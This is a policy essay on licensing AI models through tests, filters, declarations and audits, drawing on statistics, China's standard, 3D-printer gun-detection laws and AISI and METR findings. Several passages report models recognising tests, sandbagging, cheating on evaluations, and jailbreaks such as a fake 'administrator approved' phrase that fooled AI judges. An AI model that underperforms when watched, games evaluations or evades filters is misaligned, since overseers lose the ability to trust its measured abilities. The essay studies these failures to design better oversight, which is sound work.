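The test separates a 97% model from a 90% model very well, but a model near the pass mark has close to even odds of passing. One that exactly meets the standard fails 43% of the time, and it must also pass the other tests. If it exactly met the standard on both answer tests and both refusal tests, and the samples were independent, it would pass all four only about 9% of the time. NetEase's advice to aim for 97% therefore makes sense even if officials never require more than 95%.

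A company is more likely to pass if it can draw new samples and report only the best result. A model with a 93% refusal rate passes one draw in ten, but it has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in ten fresh draws from a large question bank. The Chinese standard doesn't limit the number of draws. A regulator can prevent this selective reporting by drawing the sample itself or by requiring the company to report every attempt.

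#### Failures that the average hides

A model can also meet an overall pass mark while failing completely on one subject. Suppose a Chinese provider's refusal bank has the minimum 500 questions, including the minimum 20 on a particular risk. The model answers all 20 when it should refuse, and refuses the other 480. A sample of 300 will contain about 12 of the 20, which is below the limit of 15 wrong answers, so the model passes about 95% of the time. If an American regulator copied this design and made biology one subject among 17, Tarnside's model could answer every question about pathogens and still get a licence. A regulator can prevent this by setting a separate pass mark for each serious danger, with enough questions on each to give a reliable result.

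Rare failures are harder to detect. If one dangerous prompt in 10,000 gets through Tarnside's filter, perhaps because it contains an odd string of characters, a test of 300 random dangerous prompts has about a 97% chance (0.9999^300) of missing the flaw. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is about 90%. Tarnside would need roughly 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. In general, if a test of n questions finds no failures, it supports, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate of no more than about 3/n. A perfect score on 300 questions therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%.

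Random sampling also doesn't simulate attackers, who look for flaws on purpose. A person who rephrases a request 14 times, with a 5% chance of success each time, has a better than even chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why a pass mark that is tolerable for rude jokes is far too low for pathogens. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, average compliance fell from 92.8% to 76.0% after they told the models to adopt a dangerous persona and forbade them to refuse. A regulator that cares about deliberate misuse should pay skilled people to attack the filter for a fixed number of hours, as well as running the question set. How much safety a pass on either test would show is a separate question.

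#### Mistakes in the marking

All of this assumes that the grader marks every answer correctly. Cui and colleagues asked three legal experts to judge 249 answers independently. The experts' agreement scored 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A single AI judge caught only 59% of the answers that most of the experts considered non-compliant, while three AI judges that had learned from expert corrections caught 95.5%.

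Errors of that size can decide whether a model passes. The single judge also wrongly flagged about 2% of the acceptable answers. With both kinds of error, it would report about 10% bad answers for a model whose true figure was nearly 14%, and that model would have an even chance of meeting a 90% pass mark. A rule that specifies the number of questions but lets the applicant choose the grader therefore gives the applicant some control over the pass mark.

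### Gun-detecting filters in 3D printers

The closest thing to Tarnside's filter outside AI services is software that stops a 3D printer from making guns. New York and California passed laws in 2026 that would require it. Lieb (2026), in an Associated Press report on the New York law, explains that the software would compare each design with a digital library of firearm parts and reject close matches. One method analyses shapes and dimensions, and a company that sells geometric search told Lieb the technology is ready.

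Although the Association of 3D Printing supports the laws, its head told Lieb that the technology wouldn't work, because criminals would alter their designs or print them elsewhere. A digital rights campaigner pointed out that ordinary pipes can look like gun parts, and that an S-shaped wall hook resembles a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Setting the threshold on Tarnside's filter involves the same trade-off between missing dangerous material and blocking harmless material.

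#### California's retreat from approving the software

California legislators rewrote the approval procedure in AB 2047 twice before the bill became law on 26 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2047*, 2026).

Under the initial plan, the state would have approved each detection algorithm. The Department of Justice or another agency would have studied known gun designs, published a performance standard, accepted applications and certified the algorithms that met the standard. It could also have revoked a certificate. According to the California Legislature's analysis, applicants would have had to list the gun files they used to design the algorithm, give the state access for testing and explain how the technology worked. Printer makers would then have declared that each printer model contained a certified algorithm. None of these laws came closer to requiring a state-approved classifier, and an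 AI regulator could copy this plan with few changes.

The next version dropped certification. The department would still have published a performance standard, but each manufacturer would have declared that its printers had detection software, and the department would have listed those printers as legal to sell.

Under the version that became law, the main requirement can't begin until ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes a standard for gun-blocking technology (Udinmwen, 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). From July 2027 at the latest, the department must check every quarter whether ASTM has done so. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its own minimum performance standards. A year after that, selling a printer without compliant technology becomes illegal. The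 department may let manufacturers certify themselves. If ASTM hasn't published a standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the sales ban may never start.

California has enacted a law that makes release conditional on a test it does not specify. If ASTM published in June 2027 and the department took all the time it is allowed, the ban would begin around mid-2030.

#### New York's working group

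Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, New York state agencies and the state university convene a working group of experts in 3D printing, AI, firearms and consumer safety. The group recommends minimum standards for detection algorithms and safeguards against circumvention, and a state agency then turns these into regulations. If the group finds the technology infeasible, the agency doesn't have to issue any rules until the group changes its mind. The section contains no procedure for certifying individual algorithms.

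Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* gives the timetable. The governor signed the law on 27 May 2026, and the group must meet within 90 days and has a year to report. The rules follow nine months later and take legal force a year after that, in about May 2029.

A three-year wait is tolerable for printers but looks very long for AI, because a filter designed for today's models may have to work on quite different ones by the time the rule begins. The feasibility clauses are still worth copying, since they spare a regulator from enforcing a test that nobody can pass. An AI law could add a temporary requirement for the waiting period. For example, it could require Tarnside to run the best available public test and report the result, without setting a pass mark.

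### Who writes the tests, and why some must stay secret

The people who understand these tests best often work for the companies that have to pass them. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft China's standard, along with universities and state bodies. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that New York's working group has no peer review requirement and could fill up with established manufacturers. A large printer company might prefer a standard that only its own software can meet, and a large AI developer might prefer a biology test that costs $2 million to run.

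If officials leave the companies out, they may write a test that doesn't work. A reasonable compromise is to let company experts propose tests and give the vote to people who don't sell models. The regulator should also publish its reasons. CSET reports that China has often waited months to publish the full text of new AI safety standards, so companies may have to prepare for requirements that outsiders can't examine.

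Someone also has to keep the tests current. China's weekly and monthly schedule suits censorship because forbidden topics change with the news. Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers* describes a Washington State proposal under which the attorney general would update the library of gun files at least once a year. A biology test probably needs updating at an interval between these two, and also whenever someone finds a new way around filters. If the regulator changes the questions, it should run the old and new versions on the same few models so it can tell whether a score of 95% this year means the same as 95% last year.

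There are two reasons to keep a test secret. If Tarnside sees the questions in advance, it can tune its filter to block those 1,000 requests and little else. The test material may also be dangerous. A good biology test contains questions that an expert would ask while making a pathogen, with reference answers for the graders. New York faces a similar problem with its library of gun files. The state may share the library with printer makers and qualified experts, but anyone who gets access may not publish or sell the contents.

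That arrangement keeps the files from criminals, but applicants can still see them. If New York later tested printers on the same library, a printer could pass by recognizing only exact copies of those files and still miss a design with a slightly longer barrel. Under California's abandoned certification scheme, applicants had to list the files they had used, so the state could have tested their software on different ones.

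For Tarnside, the regulator could publish a description of the test and 200 practice questions, and keep another 5,000 in a secure system. It would draw 1,000 of these for each application and tell Tarnside its score on each subject, without showing the questions. This would make appeals difficult. If Tarnside failed by three questions, it couldn't argue that five of the 1,000 were harmless, because it wouldn't have seen them. An independent reviewer with clearance would have to read the questions on its behalf.

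## What a passed test or an installed filter shows about safety

Suppose Tarnside's service blocks 960 of the regulator's 1,000 secret questions and gets its licence. This gives the regulator some evidence that the service is safe, but some unsafe models pass such tests and some safe ones fail. A false pass is the approval of a model that is unsafe by the regulator's own standard. How often false passes happen depends on how accurate the test is and how many unsafe models companies submit.

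### The chance that an approved model is unsafe

Let u be the share of applicants that are unsafe, d the share of unsafe models that the test catches, and f the share of safe models that it wrongly fails. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is unsafe given that it passed is

P(unsafe | pass) = u(1 − d) / [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of applicants that are unsafe and pass. The denominator is the share that pass, safe or not.

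Suppose 1,000 models are submitted for approval, 5% of them are unsafe, and the test catches 80% of the unsafe models but wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Of the 50 unsafe models, 40 fail and 10 pass. Of the 950 safe models, 95 fail and 855 pass. So 10 of the 865 approved models, or about 1.2%, are unsafe. If the test catches only 40% of the unsafe models, 30 of them pass, and the unsafe share of approved models rises to about 3.4%.

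Both results improve on the original 5%, but with the better test, 95 of the 135 refused models, or 70%, are safe. Refused applicants will complain, usually with good reason, and the easiest way to satisfy them is to lower the pass mark, which lets more unsafe models through.

How much a pass shows about safety also depends on the share of applicants that are unsafe. If 30% of them were unsafe, the same 80% test would approve 60 unsafe models and 630 safe ones, so 8.7% of licensed models would be unsafe. A licence can therefore become less reassuring as models get more dangerous, even if the test's accuracy stays the same.

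A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two tests had the same error rates and their errors were independent, only about 0.26% of the models that passed both would be unsafe. But two sets of written biology questions will probably miss the same unsafe models, so the second set would add little.

Nobody knows these rates for AI models. To measure d, the regulator needs a group of models that it already knows to be unsafe, but it runs the test because it doesn't know which models are unsafe. One solution is to make some unsafe models on purpose. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, ran a similar exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse than it can. A regulator could secretly include a few deliberately unsafe models among the real applications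 and count how many its own testers caught.

### Why unsafe models pass

A company can tune its model to a test on purpose, but honest tests of honestly submitted models also miss things.

One cause is weak elicitation, the tester's failure to draw out what the model can do. AISI found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computation an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the best models appear to be improving. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier version. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit, so the 60% is closer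 to a minimum than to a measure of what the model could do for an attacker who let it run longer. The figure is also rough because each version made only ten attempts, and two equally good versions would show a gap that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five.

If the regulator spends $100 on each attempt with Tarnside's model, it learns what a customer with $100 can get the model to do. It would learn more by testing at $10, $100 and $1,000 and checking whether the score levels off. If the score doesn't level off, the regulator shouldn't treat a low score as the limit of the model's ability.

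A test also measures only the tasks it includes. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports the OpenAI model's results on three sets of tasks. The model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, averaged 59% on longer attack scenarios, and solved none of the top-tier "Elite" challenges on real systems. A regulator would think the model had mastered hacking if it had adopted only the short challenges, and would see no ability at all if it had adopted only the Elite tier.

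Biology tests can have similar gaps. In October 2026 AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. A model that does badly on questions about pathogens might still help a poisoner by building such a tool, and a question-and-answer test wouldn't detect that. Another AISI study that month examined open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked, but its effect did not necessarily survive further training, so a passing result for the original weights may not hold for a fine-tuned copy.

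Narrow coverage can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI noted that its earlier cyber ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that beats one of them might get caught in a real company's network.

Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite countermeasures. Such an agent could probably also tell a safety test from use by a customer. If it then hides an ability, its score will be too low. Scores can also be too high, because models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it. AISI found cheating of some kind in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

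A score alone can't show whether a model deliberately underperformed. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, describes two other kinds of evidence that METR used for GPT-5. An AI reviewer read the model's reasoning and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the reviewer also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Tarnside could supply its model's reasoning, since it runs the model, but it couldn't answer questions about the model's training, which somebody else did.

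### Tests that age

AISI's cyber ranges show how quickly a good test can stop being useful. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. A second model did so within weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A newer version of Mythos then succeeded in three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten.

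AISI meanwhile built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and it took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, at a median cost of $168, and that AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold much longer. The result shows that a test can go from impossible to easy within one generation of models. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and the range contained a misconfiguration, so an ordinary ChatGPT user could not necessarily do the same.

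A regulator can use such a range to rule out a danger only while models fail the test. If a model can't break into a weakly defended network, it is probably too weak to attack a well-defended one. Once every new model can break in, the range can't distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. The regulator then has to refuse all of them, find a harder test, or license models based on their filters.

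It is also hard to predict how long a test will remain useful. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security) reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May newer models had outpaced that too. New York's rules on 3D printers will take about three years to come into force. In that time, tasks would become about 23 times longer if the length doubled every eight months, and about 200 times longer if it doubled every 4.7 months. A legislature that wrote a particular cyber range into a statute would be relying on one of those forecasts. American officials faced a version of this problem in July 2026. *AI's hacking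 skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were outpacing the cyber benchmarks just before a 1 August deadline for new testing standards.

Harder tests are getting more difficult to write. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original measure took human contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Research plans are harder to score than programs because a person has to judge whether a plan is good, while a computer can check in seconds whether a program runs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue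 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included more open-ended tasks for this reason. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. For now, a regulator can't expect to get replacement tests from the models it is testing.

Tarnside's regulator has a little more time because open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months for recent releases, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model beats a test, the regulator can start replacing it before most open models catch up. But AISI cautioned that the figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps by closed models.

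Tests of filters, by contrast, go out of date because attackers improve. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a system's safeguards on most questions in a subject. An unchanged filter could pass a test in January and fail it in March.

### How often filters are right

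A filter makes the same two kinds of error as a test, but on individual requests, and both error rates depend heavily on the material. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examined Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open-weight filter from Meta. On a curated set of 60 actions that AI agents might take, such as sending emails and making payments, it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, it flagged only 54% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of the legitimate tasks. AgentDojo supplied only 35 attacks, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 70%, but the drop is still large. Ray attributes it to the filter's categories of harmful content carrying over only partly to the rules an agent has to follow.

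Deliberate deception causes more failures. Ray added a short phrase to each AgentDojo attack saying that an administrator had already approved the request, then retested 11 AI judges. The share of attacks they missed rose clearly for eight of the judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

If Tarnside wanted a newer free filter, it could download *HaloGuard*. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), its developer's technical report, gives average rates of 9.5% for missed harmful prompts and 4.3% for false blocks across seven benchmarks. A larger version lowers the false-block rate to 3.5%. The developer argues that most of the apparent misses are labeling errors in the benchmarks. That is possible, but a regulator would want an independent reviewer to check the labels. *HaloGuard* reads only the user's request, so it can't catch a dangerous reply to an innocent-looking question.

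The best production filters cause far fewer false blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described Anthropic's first version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an improved version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it, made about 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

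One success in 198,000 attempts is better read as a measure of the effort needed to get past the filter than as evidence that the filter stops 99.9995% of harmful requests. The testers were searching for a method, and most attempts in a search fail. Once somebody has a method that works, they can use it repeatedly until the operator notices. Getting past this filter took a motivated person about 30 hours, which would discourage a curious teenager but perhaps not a terrorist group.

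### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose Tarnside handles ten million requests, and one in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a biological weapon. That makes 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 harmless ones. If the filter catches 85% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 9% of harmless ones, it stops 85 of the 100 and blocks about 900,000 harmless requests. Only about one in 10,600 blocked requests is harmful. The filter reduces the share of harmful requests among those that reach the model from ten per million to about 1.6 per million, but Tarnside would lose many customers by blocking so many harmless requests.

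The same arithmetic applied to the other published rates gives very different results.

| Filter and source of the rates | False-block rate | Harmless requests blocked in ten million | Harmful requests stopped out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, curated set | 9% | about 900,000 | 85 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, AgentDojo | 10% | about 1,000,000 | 54 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, smaller version | 4.3% | about 430,000 | about 90 |
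| Constitutional Classifiers++, real traffic | at most 0.05% | at most 5,000 | no comparable figure |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first three rows. Benchmarks often include harmless requests that look suspicious, and a question about sourdough is much easier to recognise as harmless than one about growing bacteria. Either free filter would probably block a smaller share of Tarnside's ordinary traffic than the table suggests. Finding out requires running the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and recording what it would have blocked. A regulator could ask for that number as well as a benchmark score.

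The false-block rate also affects safety, because it determines whether staff can follow up on blocked requests. If reading each one takes a minute, 900,000 of them take 15,000 hours, which is more than seven years of full-time work for one person, and Tarnside has a dozen staff. Reading 5,000 would take about 83 hours, so one person could finish in a little over two weeks and report the few customers who looked dangerous.

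Anthropic lowered the rate partly by checking in two stages. A probe, which is a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing, runs on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. Of ten million requests, the larger classifier would check about 550,000 and the system would block at most 5,000. Tarnside could build a probe too, because it has the model's weights, but it would need thousands of good training examples and someone who knew how to use them.

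Requiring a guaranteed miss rate can make a filter block most or all legitimate requests. Ray tested this with 23 AI judges on AgentDojo, using a statistical method that sets the threshold from known violations. With a target of at most 5% missed, every judge blocked everything, because there were too few known violations to justify a less strict threshold. For a target miss rate of δ, the method needs at least 1/δ − 1 known violations before it can let any request through, which is 19 for a 5% target and 999 for 0.1%. With a 10% target, one of the better judges missed only about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. The guarantee also depends on future attacks resembling the known violations, and attackers will try to make theirs different.

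A licence condition that only requires the operator to install a safety classifier is therefore weak. Tarnside could satisfy it with any filter in the table, or with one that Meta designed for a different kind of harm. A useful condition would state the detection rate on biology requests, the false-block rate on the operator's own traffic, and how long skilled attackers took to get past the filter.

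### Whether an imperfect test is worth requiring

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that these problems defeat the whole idea. The comparison with drug approval fails, in Lyons's view, because a drug's chemistry is fixed and its risks are measurable, while a language model can meet a nearly infinite range of inputs. Lyons argues that developers with full access to their models can't predict or eliminate the models' failures, so a government certificate offers "at most a false sense of security". Lyons also points out that Anthropic held back Mythos after its own tests, though no law required it to.

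People who favour release gates can reply that an imperfect test still removes the worst cases and forces companies to measure. Lyons concedes that certification can reduce some risks. In the first worked example, a test that misses a fifth of the 50 unsafe models still keeps the other 40 off the market.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra supports the point about measurement. The company rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's own rules required extra safeguards before release for a model with that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is still a lot for a model that can break into a hardened network. But without the measurements, OpenAI would have had much less reason to add safeguards, and outsiders would have had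 no figure to object to. Lyons could fairly answer that OpenAI, like Anthropic, did this without a government licence, but a legal requirement matters more for a company that would rather not test its models.

Whether a gate removes the worst cases depends on which unsafe models it catches. Suppose that of the 50 unsafe applicants, 45 are moderately dangerous and five are extremely dangerous. A test that catches 40 of the 45 and none of the five still has an 80% detection rate, and still only 1.2% of approved models are unsafe, but all five extremely dangerous models are approved. This could happen if the most capable models are also the best at recognising tests. The supporters' reply is therefore strongest for dangers a model cannot hide, such as a filter that plainly lets pathogen questions through, and weakest when a highly capable model may be underperforming on purpose.

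The reply also depends on what people do once they see the licence. Tarnside's customers might connect an approved model to laboratory equipment they would otherwise have kept away from it, and Tarnside might stop reading its alarms. The better test cuts the number of unsafe models on the market from 50 to 10, so this false confidence would cancel the benefit only if it made each remaining model five times as harmful, which seems unlikely. The test that catches only 40% leaves 30 unsafe models, so a two-thirds increase in the harm from each would be enough, which is easier to imagine. A regulator with a weak test could reduce the danger by printing on the licence what it tested, how much it spent on each attempt, and the date the result expires.

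## Evidence from declarations, auditors and government testers

Tarnside tells the regulator that its service blocked 960 of the 1,000 secret requests. No official watched the test, so the regulator has to decide whether to believe the figure. Tarnside might never have run the test, or might have run it ten times and reported the best score. It might have used a stricter filter than the one its customers get, or might plan to switch the filter off once it has the licence. It might also have made an honest mistake, such as counting error messages as refusals.

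The regulator can accept Tarnside's own declaration, backed by a penalty if it is false, rely on an outside auditor, or run the test itself. Independent checks cost money, and even a government tester can miss some of these deceptions.

### What a signed declaration can establish

A signed declaration is a legal statement by the operator that it has met a requirement. In a signed page, a Tarnside director might name the model and filter version, give the test's date and score, and promise that the filter checks every customer's requests. The regulator needs no access to Tarnside's computers, and the declaration costs Tarnside little beyond the test itself.

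Most of the declaration's value comes from the penalty for lying. Suppose skipping the test saves Tarnside $200,000 and the fine for a false declaration is $1 million. On average, lying saves the company money if the regulator has less than a 20% chance of finding out. If nobody inspects the company, the regulator would find out only through an accident, a leak or an employee's report.

The wording of a declaration also matters. A prosecutor could hardly disprove a statement that Tarnside takes biological risks seriously. But if the law requires Tarnside to keep the relevant records, a prosecutor should be able to use them to check a statement that version 3.2 of the filter blocked 960 requests on 4 May.

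#### Europe's model reports

European declarations are much more detailed. A developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report is due by the time the developer puts a model with systemic risk on the market. It describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning.

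For each relevant evaluation, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These show an official what the test was like, but five samples can't confirm a score. If the developer had marked 2% of the answers wrongly, five samples would have about a 10% chance of including at least one error, while 200 samples would have a 98% chance. The developer also draws the samples, so the official has to trust that they are random.

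The code also calls for outside evaluators, with two exceptions. CSIS explains that a developer doesn't need one if the model is similar to another that counts as safe, or if the developer can't find adequate experts. The second exception could apply often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. A company that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that lies in a model report therefore risks an inspection, but it can launch without waiting for a reply because the report isn't an application for permission.

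#### The American states

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the technical expertise. It also gives public bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks for use in later legislation.

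The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without compulsory outside checks, the state will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could truthfully publish that it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and it could drop a commitment by publishing a new policy.

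SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. These rules let the state punish a developer that claims to run a test and doesn't. ARI's stronger point is that they don't let it punish a developer for skipping a test it never promised to run. A release gate would fix that problem by having the regulator choose the test.

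Illinois law requires better evidence than California law does. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York both required outside evaluation in a version of their bills but removed the requirement before the final text. Developers in those two states only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed a law in July mandating annual independent audits for major frontier developers.

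Without audits, employees are the most likely to expose a false declaration. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act. Legal protection would help less at Tarnside, where perhaps three of the dozen staff understand the filter, so management could easily guess who had reported a false declaration.

#### Attestations from DNA suppliers

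Companies that make synthetic DNA to order have a problem much like Tarnside's. They screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but they have to avoid turning away too many legitimate biologists.

In 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that attest to screening. The government put the duty on buyers it already funded, so it didn't need a new law to regulate the suppliers. The office revised the framework later that year. In May 2025 an executive order required the office to revise or replace it again within 90 days and to encourage verifiable screening, but the office missed the deadline.

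Independent checks of screening have found that suppliers can miss disguised orders for dangerous material. A supplier may sign its attestation honestly and still have a poor filter. Tarnside's declaration would have the same weakness if it only confirmed that a filter was running, so the regulator should also ask for the filter's measured error rates.

The buyer's duty is worth copying. Federal agencies and grant holders could agree to buy access to AI models only from hosts that attest to filtering requests for help with biological weapons. This would cover Tarnside, whose revenue is too small for most of the frontier laws to apply, but not a host whose customers are all private.

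### What an outside auditor can check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor works from non-public information. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

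| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | Deliberate deception | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, with filters on and off; some internal information; the company's written statements | Unlikely to catch it | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to the system's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Better placed, but still more likely to catch mistakes | Expected by mid-2026 |
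| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any area of concern | Aims to address it | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Aims to rule out any that matters | Not yet feasible |

They want every frontier developer to start with at least AAL-1, and the most advanced companies to move up to AAL-2 soon.

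At AAL-1, an auditor would send Tarnside's service a private set of dangerous requests, once with the filter on and once with it off. This would reveal whether Tarnside had skipped the test, had no filter or had badly miscounted its score. But Tarnside would know which account belongs to the auditor and could apply a stricter filter to that account alone.

An AAL-2 auditor would repeat a sample of Tarnside's tests, read the logs, and ask the engineers separately how they chose the threshold. If Tarnside had run the test ten times and reported one result, the logs should show the other nine. The auditor would also build a statistical signature of the model from its outputs, to check whether customers get the model that the auditor examined. Comparing which requests the service blocks for customers and for the auditor could reveal a special filter for auditors. Tarnside could still deceive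 the auditor by forging the logs and coaching the engineers, although more people would have to keep the secret.

The cost of an audit would vary widely between Brundage and colleagues' levels. If auditors charged $2,000 per person per day, two people working for 30 days would cost $120,000, or 3% of Tarnside's annual sales of $4 million. Four people working for 80 days would cost $640,000, or 16%. A frontier developer could easily afford either audit, but the larger one could put Tarnside out of business.

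#### Access to the model

Auditors often can't examine a model without the developer's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. The ordinary interface doesn't provide enough access for many rigorous audits, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats.

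Tarnside's auditor starts from a better position because the weights are public. The auditor can download the model and test its biology capabilities without asking anyone, so the auditor would find out if Tarnside understated them. Only the filter, the logs and Tarnside's own practices are private.

The auditor and the company need to agree on terms for the private part. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four subjects for the agreement: access rights, security, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. The company might insist that the auditor use company laptops, take no copies off the premises and let it log everything they open. These precautions are reasonable when the auditor can see unpublished weights or a filter's weak points. But the paper warns that too much company control over access, notes or records could undermine the auditor's independence. If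 Tarnside can delete the auditor's notes, for example, a clean report is much weaker evidence.

#### Accurate audits that mislead

An audit's findings can all be correct and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms that could occur at Tarnside.

The auditor might examine Tarnside's main service without knowing that one large customer has a private version with no filter. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness", and it is why they want auditors to look at a whole company instead of one product. Or Tarnside might pass the audit and relax the filter's threshold a week later, after complaints from microbiology students. The model's weights would be unchanged, so the audit would still appear valid. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state the conditions under which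 its conclusions hold, and want those conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions change. For Tarnside, the conditions would include the versions of the model and the filter, the threshold, and the tools the model can use.

### Who accredits the auditors

A regulator that relies on auditors needs to know that they are competent and independent. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September in favour of standards for independent evaluators. The industry has no established accrediting body yet.

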